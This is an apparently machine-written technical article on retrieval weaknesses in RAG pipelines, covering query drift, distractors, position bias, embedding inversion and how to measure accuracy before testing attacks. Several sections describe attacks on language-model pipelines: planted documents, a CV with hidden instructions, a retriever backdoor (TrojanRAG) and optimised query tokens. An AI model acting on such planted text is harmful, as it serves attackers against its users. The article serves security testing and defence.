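# Attacks on the retrieval stage of RAG pipelines: query drift, planted and distracting documents, position bias and embedding inversion

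## How a RAG pipeline works and who can interfere with it

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question and puts them into a language model's prompt, and the model uses them to write its answer. Organisations use RAG to build assistants that answer questions about manuals, contracts or medical guidelines, because they can update the collection without retraining the model and can trace an answer to its source.

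A RAG pipeline's answer depends on what its search returns. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that an attacker can therefore change the answer by changing the search results, without touching the model or the prompt that the user sees. The search can also go wrong without an attacker.

### One question, from document to answer

Suppose a customer asks an online shop's assistant how long she has to return a laptop. The shop's software starts work before she asks, by cutting each document into passages, a step known as chunking. It does this because a whole handbook is too long to compare with a question and often too long to paste into a prompt. If a cut falls between the heading "Laptops" and the words "within 30 days", no single passage contains the answer.

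A neural network called an embedding model then turns each passage into an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers (a vector) that represents the passage's meaning. Texts on the same subject have embeddings that lie close together. A vector store, a database built for embeddings, holds them and finds the ones nearest to any new vector.

When the question arrives, the pipeline embeds it too, and the retriever scores the passages against it. The usual scores are the dot product and the cosine similarity, which is the dot product divided by the lengths of the two vectors:

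$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The retriever keeps the k passages with the highest scores. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, write this top-k rule as

$$R(q,\mathcal{D})=\operatorname{Top}_k\left(\{\sigma(E(q),E(D_i))\}_{i=1}^{N}\right)$$

where q is the question, D₁ to D_N are the indexed texts (in the shop's case, passages), E is the embedding model and σ is the chosen score.

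Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions or more, but two are enough to illustrate the rule. In this example, the customer's question has the embedding (0.8, 0.6), and the collection holds three passages.

| Passage | Text | Embedding | Cosine with the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Customers may return laptops within 30 days of delivery. | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 |
| B | Laptop repairs usually take 10 days. | (1, 0) | 0.80 |
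| C | The shop closes on public holidays. | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.00 |

For passage A, the sum is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. All the vectors have length 1, so their dot products equal their cosine similarities. With k = 2, the retriever returns A, the gold passage (the one that contains the answer), and B, a distractor that is about laptops and days but does not answer the question.

Small changes to this example show most of what can go wrong. The rule sets no minimum score, so with k = 3 even the passage on public holidays reaches the prompt. If somebody adds two passages with the embedding (0.8, 0.6), both score 1.00 and A drops out of the top two. If a rewording moves the question's embedding to (1, 0), A falls to 0.60 and B rises to 1.00, so with k = 1 the rule retrieves B instead of the gold passage, even though the collection has not changed. The ranking also depends on the choice of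 score. If B's embedding were (2, 0), its dot product with the original question would be 1.60, which would put it first, but its cosine would still be 0.80.

Retrievers that compare embeddings are called dense. Sparse retrievers compare words instead, and many pipelines run both and merge the results.

Many pipelines then use a reranker, a slower model that reads the question and each candidate passage together and reorders the candidates. The reranker may well move the repair passage down, but it cannot bring back a passage that the retriever left out.

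Context assembly follows: the software chooses, trims and orders the surviving passages and writes them into the prompt. The generator, the language model at the end of the pipeline, then produces the answer y. Tran and colleagues write this step as

$$y=F(q,R(q,\mathcal{D}),P)$$

with F for the generator and P for the instructions in the prompt. The formula treats the retrieved passages as a set, and a set has no order. A prompt does have one, and it has a limited length too. Palanisamy, Chalapathi and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, call context construction a critical and underexplored weak point for this reason: ordering, truncation and the displacement of one passage by another can all change what the generator has to work with, even after a perfect search.

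### What an outsider can reach

An outsider might touch the pipeline at four places, and they differ a good deal in what it takes to get there.

| Point of access | What the access requires in practice | Weakness it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Query text | Nothing, for one's own questions. To alter another person's question, a foothold between that person and the retriever, such as a prompt template that others reuse | Query drift |
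| Documents | A way into any source that the pipeline ingests: a public web page, a shared wiki, an upload form, an insider's account, a data supplier | Planted documents; distractors written on purpose |
| Stored vectors | Read access to the vector store, its backups or its traffic, through stolen credentials, a flaw in authentication or a position at the hosting provider | Embedding inversion |
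| Passage order | For direct control, access to the application itself. Indirectly, the means to add documents or change queries, which shifts the scores | Position bias |

Documents are usually the easiest of the four to reach from outside, because many pipelines are built to take in text that other people wrote. Poisoned data can come from insiders, prompts, data seeding or unverified suppliers, according to *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*. This is an entry in a ranking of application risks from the GenAI Security Project of the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP). In its example, a job applicant needs no credentials to submit a CV with hidden text to a company that screens candidates with RAG.

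Stored vectors should be harder to access, though faults in database software can make it easier. HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, a guide for security testers, cites authentication-related flaws in Milvus, a vector database, and in RAGFlow, a RAG engine, both with a severity of 9.3 out of 10. It also describes a weaker kind of access in shared systems. If the search runs over every customer's vectors before the application checks permissions, the number of results, the distribution of scores and the response time can reveal something about another customer's documents, even though the application never returns them.

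Someone who supplies or fine-tunes the retriever can also attack the pipeline. Tran and colleagues describe TrojanRAG, an attack that trains the retriever to fetch the attacker's text whenever a question contains a trigger. The attacker needs access to the victim's supply chain rather than access as a user.

Attackers differ in knowledge as well as reach. An attacker with black-box access to a component sees only its outputs. One with white-box access also sees its internal parameters and can use them to calculate which change of wording will change a score. Tran and colleagues add a grey-box level between these for attackers who can call the embedding model through an API or read the probabilities that the generator assigns to its words.

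This kind of access is defined separately for each component of the pipeline. Phantom and AgentPoison, two attacks in the same survey, assume white-box access to both the retriever and the generator, whereas RIPRAG needs only black-box access. An attacker can often get white-box access to a retriever without breaking in. If the shop uses an embedding model with published weights, anyone who knows or guesses which model it is can download it. A test report that calls an attack "white-box" without naming the component leaves out information readers need to judge the attack.

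### Attacks, faults and leaks

The literature often groups different kinds of weakness together as attacks. For example, Tran and colleagues classify work on typographical errors that disrupt retrieval as black-box corpus poisoning, alongside work on passages that attackers write to supply a false answer. Testers do better to separate deliberate manipulation, ordinary faults and loss of confidentiality, because each needs its own test and remedy.

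Planted documents are texts that an attacker deliberately adds to the collection so that the system will retrieve them and serve the attacker's aims. Xu and colleagues describe these aims in standard computer security terms. An attack on integrity makes the system produce or act on content the attacker chose, and an attack on availability makes it refuse or fail to answer legitimate questions. A test of planted documents has to state who the attacker is, what they can access or change, and which outcome counts as success.

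Query drift, distractors and position bias are ordinary faults that an attacker could exploit. Users misspell and rephrase their questions, and any large collection contains passages that resemble the question without answering it. Position bias, a generator's tendency to use a passage more or less according to its place in the prompt, is a property of the model. An attacker can alter the query with GGPP, which Xu and colleagues list among their examples. It appends optimised tokens to a question so that the retriever returns false documents. An attacker can also write a distractor on purpose, which makes it a planted document, or crowd the gold passage into a position where the generator is less likely to use it. Researchers can measure these faults without an attacker by using ordinary questions with known answers.

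Embedding inversion reconstructs text from its embedding. This breaches confidentiality but does not itself degrade answers. If an intruder copied the shop's entire vector store and recovered every passage, the assistant would answer customers exactly as before, and no accuracy test would detect the breach.

Inversion can still help an attacker who wants to change answers. Tran and colleagues describe a 2024 method by Zhuang and colleagues that inverts the centroid of the targeted questions' embeddings into a passage. The attacker then plants this passage, which damages the answers.

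### Where OWASP puts these weaknesses

OWASP's list of the ten main risks in applications built on language models is a common checklist for security teams. Vector and embedding weaknesses entered it with the 2025 edition, in eighth place. The OWASP GenAI Security Project defines the category there by how an application generates, stores or retrieves embeddings, and gives five examples of risk:

- unauthorised access and data leakage
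- leaks between users who share a database, together with conflicts between sources that contradict each other
- embedding inversion
- data poisoning
- alteration of the model's behaviour

The OWASP list mixes attacks, faults and leaks. OWASP notes that poisoning can be intentional or unintentional, and its example of altered behaviour involves no adversary. In that example, a model's answer to a person overwhelmed by student debt is factually correct but less empathetic after retrieval. OWASP lists embedding inversion separately and includes planted documents under data poisoning. It does not name query drift, distractors or position bias, and the closest item is its remark on contradictory sources.

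Planted documents could also fit other entries on the OWASP list. The CV with hidden text gives the model instructions, which is prompt injection, the first entry. The fourth entry, data and model poisoning, also covers manipulated embedding data. Two testers could therefore correctly report the same finding under different headings.

The next edition, the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), came out in August 2026. According to OWASP's web page, it has updated rankings and expanded coverage. In a September 2 press release, the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) says its members also tested their judgement against thousands of real incidents. Neither source describes the entry on vector and embedding weaknesses, but two secondary accounts rank it ninth, Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* and SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*,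 which was produced in partnership with OWASP.

The drop of one place is poor evidence that the risk has shrunk. Unbounded consumption and misinformation moved above the category, while improper output handling fell below it. The ranking also rests mostly on opinion. ReversingLabs, a security vendor, reports that the project's leaders based three-quarters of the weighting on a community vote and one quarter on incident data. The incident data covered 6,639 incidents with enough detail to classify.

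SC Media says the new entry covers RAG, AI memory and semantic search, and lists the dangers as poisoned retrieval results, information extraction and badly separated customer data. HackerDNA also mentions semantic caches and deduplication. It adds that many of these attacks exploit the geometry of the vector space, so they can work even when the retrieved text contains nothing malicious, in which case a filter that looks for suspicious instructions would find nothing to block.

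### How two surveys divide the field

Tran and colleagues sort attacks by what the attacker wants to harm: accuracy, fairness or privacy. They sort defences by when the defender acts: at retrieval, at reranking, during generation, or afterwards, when someone traces a bad answer to its source. Xu and colleagues sort attacks by where the attacker first acts. They identify four attack surfaces, each with a matching layer of defence: poisoning before retrieval, manipulation of retrieval, exploitation of the retrieved context, and extraction of private knowledge.

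The same attack can fall into different categories in the two schemes. Both surveys cover a backdoor that makes a retriever's encoder favour biased evidence about demographic groups, which Tran and colleagues classify as a fairness attack and Xu and colleagues as a manipulation of retrieval. Only Xu and colleagues have a separate category, availability, for attacks that make a system refuse to answer.

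Xu and colleagues also record whether the attacker knows the targeted questions in advance or aims at unknown future ones. A test on a fixed list of questions that the attacker has seen measures only the easier case. In their survey, 31 of the 64 attack papers cover attacks on unknown future questions, compared with 2 of the 56 defence papers.

Grouped by attack surface, 42 of the 64 papers cover poisoning, 5 cover retrieval, 1 covers retrieved context and 16 cover extraction. These figures reflect where researchers have worked, but also partly how the survey classifies attacks. For example, it counts a planted document that carries instructions as poisoning because planting it is the first step. Classification is a less convincing explanation for the imbalance in defences, where only 4 papers have a main defence that protects the collection itself.

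Both schemes leave gaps around weaknesses that are not plainly attacks. Xu and colleagues exclude benchmarks of ordinary RAG quality, so much of the research on distractors and position bias falls outside their survey. Embedding inversion is missing from their 16 extraction papers, which cover attacks that infer or extract protected content through the system's responses rather than from copied vectors. Tran and colleagues also give embedding inversion no heading of its own among privacy attacks, which they divide into membership inference (determining whether a given document is in the collection), extraction through prompts, and cases where an unauthorized user gets a more privileged component to fetch the text.

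## Measuring a baseline before testing any attack

Suppose an assistant gets 36% of questions wrong after a tester plants documents in the shop's collection. If it already got 27% wrong before the attack, the error rate rose by only 9 percentage points. The tester therefore needs to measure a baseline first, and it should show both how many errors there are and where they come from.

### Three runs that locate an error

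*Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level* (Perçin, Su and colleagues, 2025) studies reworded and misspelled questions with three kinds of run. In the closed-book run, the generator receives only the question and must answer from what it learned in training. In the oracle run, it also receives the gold passages and nothing else, as if the search were perfect. In the end-to-end run, it receives the question and whatever the retriever returns, including irrelevant passages.

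Comparing the three results for each question narrows down the cause of an error.

| Closed-book | Oracle | End-to-end | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | The pipeline supplied what the generator lacked |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | The gold passage did not reach the prompt, or other passages interfered |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | The generator could not use the gold passage, or the scoring is faulty |
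| Right | Right | Wrong | Retrieved passages led the generator away from an answer it already had |
| Right | Right | Right | The question reveals little about retrieval, because the generator may have answered from memory |

Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026), in *On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG pipelines*, ran similar tests on 2,391 questions about Wikipedia articles. Qwen 3.5 9B answered 40.0% correctly closed-book, 87.6% with the gold document alone and 81.3% with five retrieved documents. For Mistral Nemo 12B the figures were 47.5%, 84.8% and 73.9%. Every set of five included a gold document, which the researchers substituted in for 39% of the questions, so the drops of 6 and 11 points must come from the other four documents or the longer prompt rather than a failed search. Mistral Nemo also scored 4 points lower with five copies of the gold document than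 with one.

An overall score also doesn't show how many correct answers become wrong with retrieval. With the five documents, Qwen corrected 1,076 answers but got 88 wrong that it had answered correctly from memory.

### What a change in retrieval does to accuracy

Let r be the share of questions whose gold passage reaches the prompt, a_hit the accuracy on those questions, and a_miss the accuracy on the rest. Then

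$$\text{accuracy}=r\,a_{\text{hit}}+(1-r)\,a_{\text{miss}}$$

In a hypothetical test of 1,000 questions, a_hit is 0.85 and a_miss is 0.25. The table gives the number of correct answers when r is 0.80 and when it falls to 0.65.

| r | Correct, gold passage in prompt | Correct, gold passage missing | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 800 × 0.85 = 680 | 200 × 0.25 = 50 | 73% |
| 0.65 | 650 × 0.85 = 552.5 | 350 × 0.25 = 87.5 | 64% |

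The chance of a correct answer is 85% with the gold passage and 25% without it, so losing the passage lowers that chance by 0.85 − 0.25 = 0.60. A fall of 15 points in r therefore lowers accuracy by 15 × 0.60 = 9 points. *Decide Then Retrieve* (2026), a paper on when a system should search, uses a simpler measure. It multiplies the probability of a correct retrieval by the probability of a correct answer given that retrieval. With the numbers above, that product falls from 68% to 55%. This overstates the damage because the product omits correct answers given without the gold passage.

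The formula is exact for any single run. Predicting 64% from the first run, however, assumes that a_hit and a_miss stay fixed when r changes, and an attack can easily change them too. If the passages that push out the gold ones state a false answer, a_miss might drop to 0.10, and accuracy would be 59% instead of 64%. A planted document retrieved alongside the gold passage can lower a_hit without changing r. A tester should measure all three quantities again under attack and treat the 64% as a reference point.

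The assumption can also fail when an ordinary setting changes. Muthyam (2026), in *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, raised the number of retrieved passages from two to five on 500 questions. The share of prompts containing the answer rose from 69.9% to 79.6%, but the share of generated answers that exactly matched the reference fell from 45.5% to 36.7%. The generator was FLAN-T5-base, a small older model, with input cut off at 512 tokens (word fragments). Prompts averaged 470 tokens at five passages, so truncation may explain part of the fall. Larger models may not show the same pattern.

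a_hit can differ from the oracle score, and a_miss from the closed-book score, so neither score is a safe substitute. *A unified foundational framework for knowledge injection and evaluation* (2026) reports a test on combustion science in which the search found the source segment for 43.7% of questions. Accuracy was about 70% on those and about 50% on the others. With the right segment in the prompt, accuracy was still 17 points below the upper bound, which the study attributes to the other segments retrieved with it. a_miss can exceed the closed-book score because a passage that nobody labelled as gold may still contain the answer. Ross and colleagues found such cases when they checked by hand.

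When a question needs several facts, r should count it only if all its gold passages reach the prompt. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, tested 50 questions that each needed two to four facts from a collection of 609 news articles. The search found at least one relevant chunk far more reliably than it found all of them.

### Evidence lost before and after the search

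Recall@k measures what the retriever finds, but r depends on what the generator receives, and passages can lose content before or after the search. Muthyam's chunking and filtering destroyed the answers to 23 of the 500 questions when passages were 80 tokens long, but only 3 when they were 140 tokens long, and no retriever could have recovered those answers.

Losses after the search are easier to miss because the retrieval score still looks good. Ozturk and Aydiner (2026), in *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)*, tested a system on 250 answerable questions. Its search selected text containing the answer for 221 of them, a recall of 88%, but the code that packed this text into the prompt dropped it in 118 of those cases. Only 103 of the 250 prompts (41%) contained the answer. After Ozturk and Aydiner repaired the packing code and set a budget of 8,000 tokens, all 221 prompts kept the text.

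This evidence has several limits:

- The authors checked only whether the text was present in the prompt. They did not show that the repair improved any answers.
- Both authors are affiliated with the organisation that develops the system, and no outside group has replicated the result.
- The question-by-question record of the original repaired run is missing, although a later run with newer code gave the same totals.

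Loose matching does not explain the loss. When only whole-word matches counted, the old code still lost 130 of 219 cases, while the repaired code kept all 219. This is good evidence of a serious fault in one system, but it does not show how common such faults are. A tester can easily check for one by saving the final prompt for each question and searching it for the gold passage.

Pipelines that shorten documents before prompting need the same check. Ross and colleagues tested several ways of cutting documents to under 4% of their length. Snippets chosen by word overlap with the question kept the answer in 52.8% of gold documents, and the four generators' accuracy fell to 58–61%. Summaries written by Llama 3.3 70B were even shorter but kept the answer in 95.2% of gold documents, and accuracy stayed within 2.3 points of the baseline.

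### Scoring the answers

The simplest scoring rule is to check whether the reference answer appears as a string in the generator's output. Ozturk and Aydiner found that such a rule counts "6" as present in "16" or "600". At the laptop shop, an assistant that promised 300 days for returns would be marked correct when the right answer is 30. Matching whole words prevents this particular error. Ozturk and Aydiner had also used a substring rule to compare two sizes of model, which scored 8.0% and 8.8%. They could not rescore the models because the original outputs no longer existed, so testers should keep the raw answers.

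String matching can also affect the measured value of r. Muthyam notes that short answers such as "South" or "VH1" occur in many unrelated passages, and so counts a retrieval as correct only if the passage comes from the right source paragraph.

Exact matching has the opposite problem because it rejects "thirty days" when the reference is "30 days". For this reason, Ross and colleagues instead used a language model, Qwen 2.5 32B, to judge each answer against the reference. Perçin and colleagues kept string matching because scores can change with the choice of judge model.

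Model judges have tended to be too strict in the studies that checked them against people. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), a judge working from reference answers wrongly accepted 5 of 624 answers and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references were incomplete. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared a judge with human raters on GPT-4o's answers to legal questions. They agreed on 88.3% of the answers, but the humans accepted 72.0% and the judge only 62.1%, a gap larger than the 9-point loss in the invented example.

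*Judging Against the Reference* (2026) finds that judges tend to follow their own knowledge when it conflicts with the reference answer. This matters for tests built on altered facts and for private collections, where the correct answer may differ from what is usual elsewhere.

If a judge makes the same errors with and without an attack, much of the error cancels in the comparison. But if the attack also changes the style of the answers, for instance by making them longer or more hedged, and the judge is stricter with that style, the comparison will be biased. A tester can check for this by having a person score a sample of answers from both runs without knowing which run each came from.

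### How many questions to use

A test on a sample of questions gives an uncertain estimate of accuracy. For n independent questions and an accuracy of p, the usual approximate 95% margin is

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 73%, the margin of error is about ±3 points for 1,000 questions and ±9 points for 100. If a tester used one set of 100 questions for the baseline and a different set for the attack, the margin on the difference would be about ±13 points, so the 9-point loss in the example could not be distinguished from chance.

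Using the same questions in both runs helps a great deal, because questions that are easy or hard in both runs no longer add noise. Only the questions whose result changes matter. Suppose that under attack 11 of the 100 answers change from right to wrong and 2 from wrong to right. The net loss is still 9 points, but the margin is now about ±7, so the interval excludes zero. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results of this kind, compares the two counts:

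$$\chi^2=\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}=\frac{(11-2)^2}{11+2}\approx 6.2$$

Here b is the number of answers lost and c the number gained. A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, but with so few changes an exact version of the test is better. It also gives a significant result here (p ≈ 0.02). Ross and colleagues used McNemar's test on their 2,391 questions, and it detected a drop from 81.3% to 79.9%.

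The same pairing works for defences, where attack success rate alone can hide a loss of correct answers.

Some answers will change even without an attack, because a generator can produce different outputs from the same input. Ozturk and Aydiner cite work by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy varied by up to 15% across repeated runs of models configured to be deterministic. Running the baseline twice shows how much the answers vary. Repeated runs do not replace more questions, since three answers to one question are not three independent tests.

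### Buried evidence and frontier agents

Most of the measurements above come from small models. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) audited six frontier models in September 2026. The models worked as agents, searching folders of synthetic financial documents with their own tools instead of receiving passages from a fixed retriever. Each answered 41 questions three times in two conditions. The folder held only the relevant documents in the "clean" condition, much as in an oracle run, and the whole collection in the "buried" condition.

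| Model | Clean | Buried | Change in points | Clear drop without two defective questions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.9% | 78.9% | −4.1 | No |
| Claude Fable 5 | 89.4% | 77.9% | −11.6 | No |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.4% | 80.5% | −8.9 | Borderline |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 87.0% | 74.0% | −13.0 | Yes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.2% | 67.5% | −17.8 | Yes |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 82.9% | 74.0% | −8.9 | No |

All six scores fell, but the sample is small. Sánchez calculated the uncertainty by resampling whole questions, since the three attempts at a question are related. With all 41 questions, the interval for the drop excluded zero for four models. Two questions proved defective when checked against their source documents, and without them only Qwen and Gemini showed a clear drop. Sánchez does not rank the models, because nearly all the differences between them are within sampling noise.

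When the evidence was buried, the agents also made 1.6 to 3.2 times as many tool calls, and each correct answer cost 1.6 to 7.0 times as much. Claude Fable 5 had to answer after exhausting its search budget in 55% of these attempts, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 20%, so their scores partly reflect the budget. The design cannot separate failures to find a document from failures to use it. That would require a record of which evidence reached each model's context, the agents' equivalent of r.

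The grader also made errors, mostly by rejecting correct answers in an unexpected form, such as "$8.4M" for "$8.4 million". On one question, the reference answer required a detail that the question had not asked for. Only 12 of 36 attempts passed, all from three models that happened to include the detail, so the faulty reference created a difference between models.

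## How changes to the query change what is retrieved

Query drift is a change in the query's wording that moves retrieval away from what the user wanted. The term comes from information retrieval, the study of search systems, where it referred to a side effect of a useful technique.

Searchers and document writers often use different words for the same thing. A customer may ask about "sending back" a laptop when the handbook uses the word "returns". Search systems have long handled this with query expansion, which adds related words to the query. In one common method, pseudo-relevance feedback, the system searches once, assumes that the top results are relevant, and adds words from them to the query for a second search. *When More Reformulations Hurt* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2026) recounts that expansion finds documents that the original words miss, but that indiscriminate expansion pulls the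 query away from the user's intent.

The Rocchio algorithm applies the same idea to vectors. In a simple form, with equal weights and no negative feedback, the new query is the old one plus the average of the top m results:

$$q'=q+\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}d_i$$

In the laptop shop's example, the question has the embedding (0.8, 0.6), the passage on returns (0.6, 0.8) and the passage on repairs (1, 0). The average of the two passages is (0.8, 0.4), and adding it to the question gives the new query (1.6, 1.0). The query's cosine with the returns passage falls from 0.96 to 0.93, while its cosine with the repairs passage rises from 0.80 to 0.85. If the system keeps repeating the step, the query approaches the direction of the average, where both passages score 0.89 and the search no longer ranks one above the other.

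Besides feedback, drift can come from users phrasing the same question differently, language models rewriting questions before searching, or an attacker adding text to them.

### Ordinary rewording

Perçin and colleagues measured the effect of ordinary rewording. They used about 1,500 questions each from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, and HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from several Wikipedia passages. They also used 378 questions from BioASQ, a biomedical set with a collection of 14.9 million texts.

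Each question was altered in five ways, with five variants of each kind. GPT-4o padded the question with unnecessary detail, made it more formal, or made it vaguer. A program added typing errors to 10% or 25% of the words by swapping letters for their neighbours on the keyboard. Padding turned a short question about the date of the Cannes film festival into a long sentence that also mentioned filmmakers, actors and the beauty of the city.

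The study covered two dense retrievers, BGE-base and Contriever, and two versions of BM25, the standard sparse method. This table gives recall@5 in per cent for BGE-base and the version of BM25 that searches only the passage text.

| Questions | Retriever | Original | Padded | Formal | Vaguer | 10% typos | 25% typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | BGE-base | 71.8 | 66.9 | 69.3 | 64.5 | 62.9 | 47.8 |
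| HotpotQA | BM25 | 60.8 | 44.7 | 54.2 | 49.4 | 54.3 | 41.9 |
| Natural Questions | BGE-base | 64.6 | 55.1 | 61.7 | 51.6 | 50.0 | 34.4 |
| Natural Questions | BM25 | 35.9 | 23.6 | 32.8 | 23.6 | 25.9 | 17.1 |
| BioASQ | BGE-base | 36.1 | 33.0 | 34.8 | 30.2 | 30.4 | 27.8 |
| BioASQ | BM25 | 45.2 | 25.0 | 37.9 | 33.4 | 35.9 | 29.9 |

Padding cost BM25 between 12 and 20 points and BGE-base between 3 and 9. Perçin and colleagues report this pattern without explaining it, but the BM25 formula suggests a reason:

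$$\text{BM25}(q,d)=\sum_{t\in q}\text{IDF}(t)\,\frac{f(t,d)\,(k_1+1)}{f(t,d)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,|d|/L\right)}$$

Here f(t,d) is the number of times the word t occurs in passage d, and IDF(t) is larger for rarer words. The constant k₁ limits how much repeated words add to the score, and b adjusts for the passage's length |d| relative to the average length L. Every word added to the question adds a term to the sum, so a passage about French actors scores higher even though the user only wanted a date. A dense model compresses the whole question into one vector, and padding on the same subject probably moves that vector only a little.

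Typing errors, by contrast, should hurt BM25 less than an embedding model. A misspelt word usually matches nothing, so BM25 loses that word's contribution to the score and keeps the rest. An embedding model breaks an unfamiliar word into fragments with other associations, which can shift the entire vector. Perçin and colleagues conclude that sparse retrievers withstand typos better, but their figures only partly support this. With 25% typos, BM25 lost fewer points of recall than BGE-base on HotpotQA (19 against 24) and Natural Questions (19 against 30), but more on BioASQ (15 against 8). On Natural Questions, BM25 had also started much lower, so it lost 52% of its original recall, compared with 47% for BGE-base. BM25 may struggle with biomedical questions because they often depend on one rare term, which a typo can prevent it from matching. Testers should therefore measure the effect of typos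 on the pipeline's own questions before relying on a sparse retriever to withstand them.

Vaguer wording lowered both retrievers' scores by between 6 and 13 points. Part of this drop is appropriate, because GPT-4o was instructed to make it unclear how to answer the question, and a question about an "artist" has more relevant passages than one about a "rapper".

Larger changes to a question did not always cause larger drops in retrieval performance. Perçin and colleagues used a separate embedding model to measure how far each altered question was from its original. Padded questions were the furthest, but vague and heavily misspelt ones often reduced retrieval performance more.

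The generator also reads the question, so a rewording can spoil an answer without changing what the retriever finds. On Natural Questions, answer accuracy mostly followed recall. On BioASQ with dense retrievers, padding and vagueness changed recall only slightly but made the answers considerably worse. For the pipeline with BGE-base and Llama 3.1 8B, changes in the answers to padded BioASQ questions correlated at only 0.05 with changes in recall, but at 0.35 with changes in the oracle run, where the generator received the gold passages. For 25% typos, the correlation was stronger with recall (0.23) than with the oracle run (0.12). All four correlations are weak, so neither the retriever nor the generator accounts for most of the individual changes.

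The three generators in that study had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the pipelines had no reranker. In *RARE*, Zeng, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of generators on 6,000 questions about financial, economic and policy documents. To measure query robustness, they always supplied the correct passage and changed only the question, by altering characters, words or grammar or by adding irrelevant information. The query-robustness score is the share of altered questions that the generator still answered correctly.

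| Model family | Query-robustness scores, from smallest to largest model |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B, 70B) | 0.549, 0.627 |
| Qwen3 (4B, 8B, 14B, 32B) | 0.575, 0.584, 0.586, 0.631 |
| GPT-4.1 (nano, mini, full) | 0.563, 0.612, 0.645 |

Larger models did better within each family. Among changes to the question, changes to words, including typos and synonyms, did the most harm, but changes to the documents mattered more. The scores don't show how much rewording reduced performance. GPT-4.1 scored 0.645, for example, but it may also have failed many of the original questions. The correct passage was always in the prompt, so the scores measure only answer generation, not retrieval.

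### When a model rewrites the query

In many pipelines, a language model now rewrites the user's question into one or more search queries, which are sent to the retriever in place of the original wording. In agentic systems, the model also reads the results and then either writes new queries or answers. Rewriting helps with questions that need several searches, but each rewrite can lose part of the question.

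*Fishing for Answers* (Lin, Su and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a system that answers questions about government documents. A user who left a company three years ago asks whether it is still possible to recover housing fund contributions. The model turns this into a query about the time limit for withdrawing money from the fund, then rewrites that query to ask about the withdrawal conditions for employees who have resigned.

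The first rewrite replaces "recover" with "withdraw". The user needs the rules on reclaiming contributions from a former employer, but withdrawal means taking money out of the fund. The second rewrite also drops the time limit. Each query looks reasonable on its own because it is still about housing funds and former employees, and the retriever correctly returns passages about ordinary withdrawals. The paper's appendix describes the same case with different wording and only one rewrite, so the example is best read as an illustration of the failure rather than a transcript.

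Lin and colleagues also measured the effect on 1,000 questions about more than 40,000 documents. They divided the questions into four levels, of which only levels 3 and 4 require reasoning to find the evidence. Qwen3-32B wrote the answers, and another model, SenseChat-5, scored them out of 100.

| System | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One search with the user's question | 89.5 | 88.5 | 76.0 | 70.0 |
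| Agent that writes its own queries | 86.5 | 86.0 | 81.0 | 80.5 |
| Agent plus a first search with the user's question | 90.0 | 89.5 | 84.0 | 82.5 |

The agent gained 5 and 10.5 points on the harder levels and lost about 3 on the easier ones. Lin and colleagues attribute the loss to query drift, because an easy question is often already a good search query. To counter this, they also ran the user's original question alongside the agent's first query, which added 3.5 points on each of the easier levels and somewhat less on the harder ones.

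The pattern fits the paper's explanation, but the extra search also gave the agent more passages to read, which could have helped by itself. A fairer control would have run a second rewritten query instead of the original. The differences are also small, and the paper reports no significance test. If the four levels were about equal in size, 3.5 points would be roughly nine questions.

The extra passages may also make the agent less likely to search again when it needs to. In a separate experiment, Lin and colleagues gave the agent incomplete evidence and padded it with irrelevant passages. The agent searched again in 95% of cases when the context held 3,000 tokens, but in only 25% when it held 12,000.

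V and colleagues use the original question to check the results of the rewritten ones. Their method, ReformIR, works as follows:

1. A language model writes several reformulations of the question, five in the main experiments.
2. BM25 searches with each of them and with the original, and the program pools the results.
3. A simple linear model estimates each document's relevance from its BM25 scores for the different queries.
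4. A reranker scores a small batch of the most promising documents, always against the original question.
5. The program adjusts the linear model to fit the reranker's scores and chooses the next batch, until it has used up its budget of 50 or 100 reranker calls.

The estimate in the third step is

$$s(d)=w_0\,\text{BM25}(q,d)+\sum_{i=1}^{m}w_i\,\text{BM25}(q_i,d)+w_f\,x_f(d)$$

where q is the original question, q₁ to q_m are the reformulations, and x_f measures how many words the document shares with documents that the reranker has already rated highly. If a reformulation brings in documents that score poorly against the original question, its weight wᵢ falls and the program spends fewer reranker calls on its results. In one example, the user wanted the ingredients of a joint injection. One reformulation asked about the ingredients' purpose and received a low weight, and recall for that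 query was 0.36 instead of 0.26.

V and colleagues tested the method on four TREC Deep Learning benchmarks, which are sets of web queries with human relevance judgements. Their largest reported gain was on the 2021 set, where the method raised recall@50 for GenQR, a rewriting method, by 33%, from 0.224 to 0.299. A plain search with the user's own words and the same reranker scored 0.242, so GenQR by itself had made retrieval worse. Gains were smaller for stronger rewriting methods. On the same set, recall@50 for Query2Doc, which has a model write an imaginary document that answers the question, rose from 0.316 to 0.354, a difference that V and colleagues do not mark as statistically significant.

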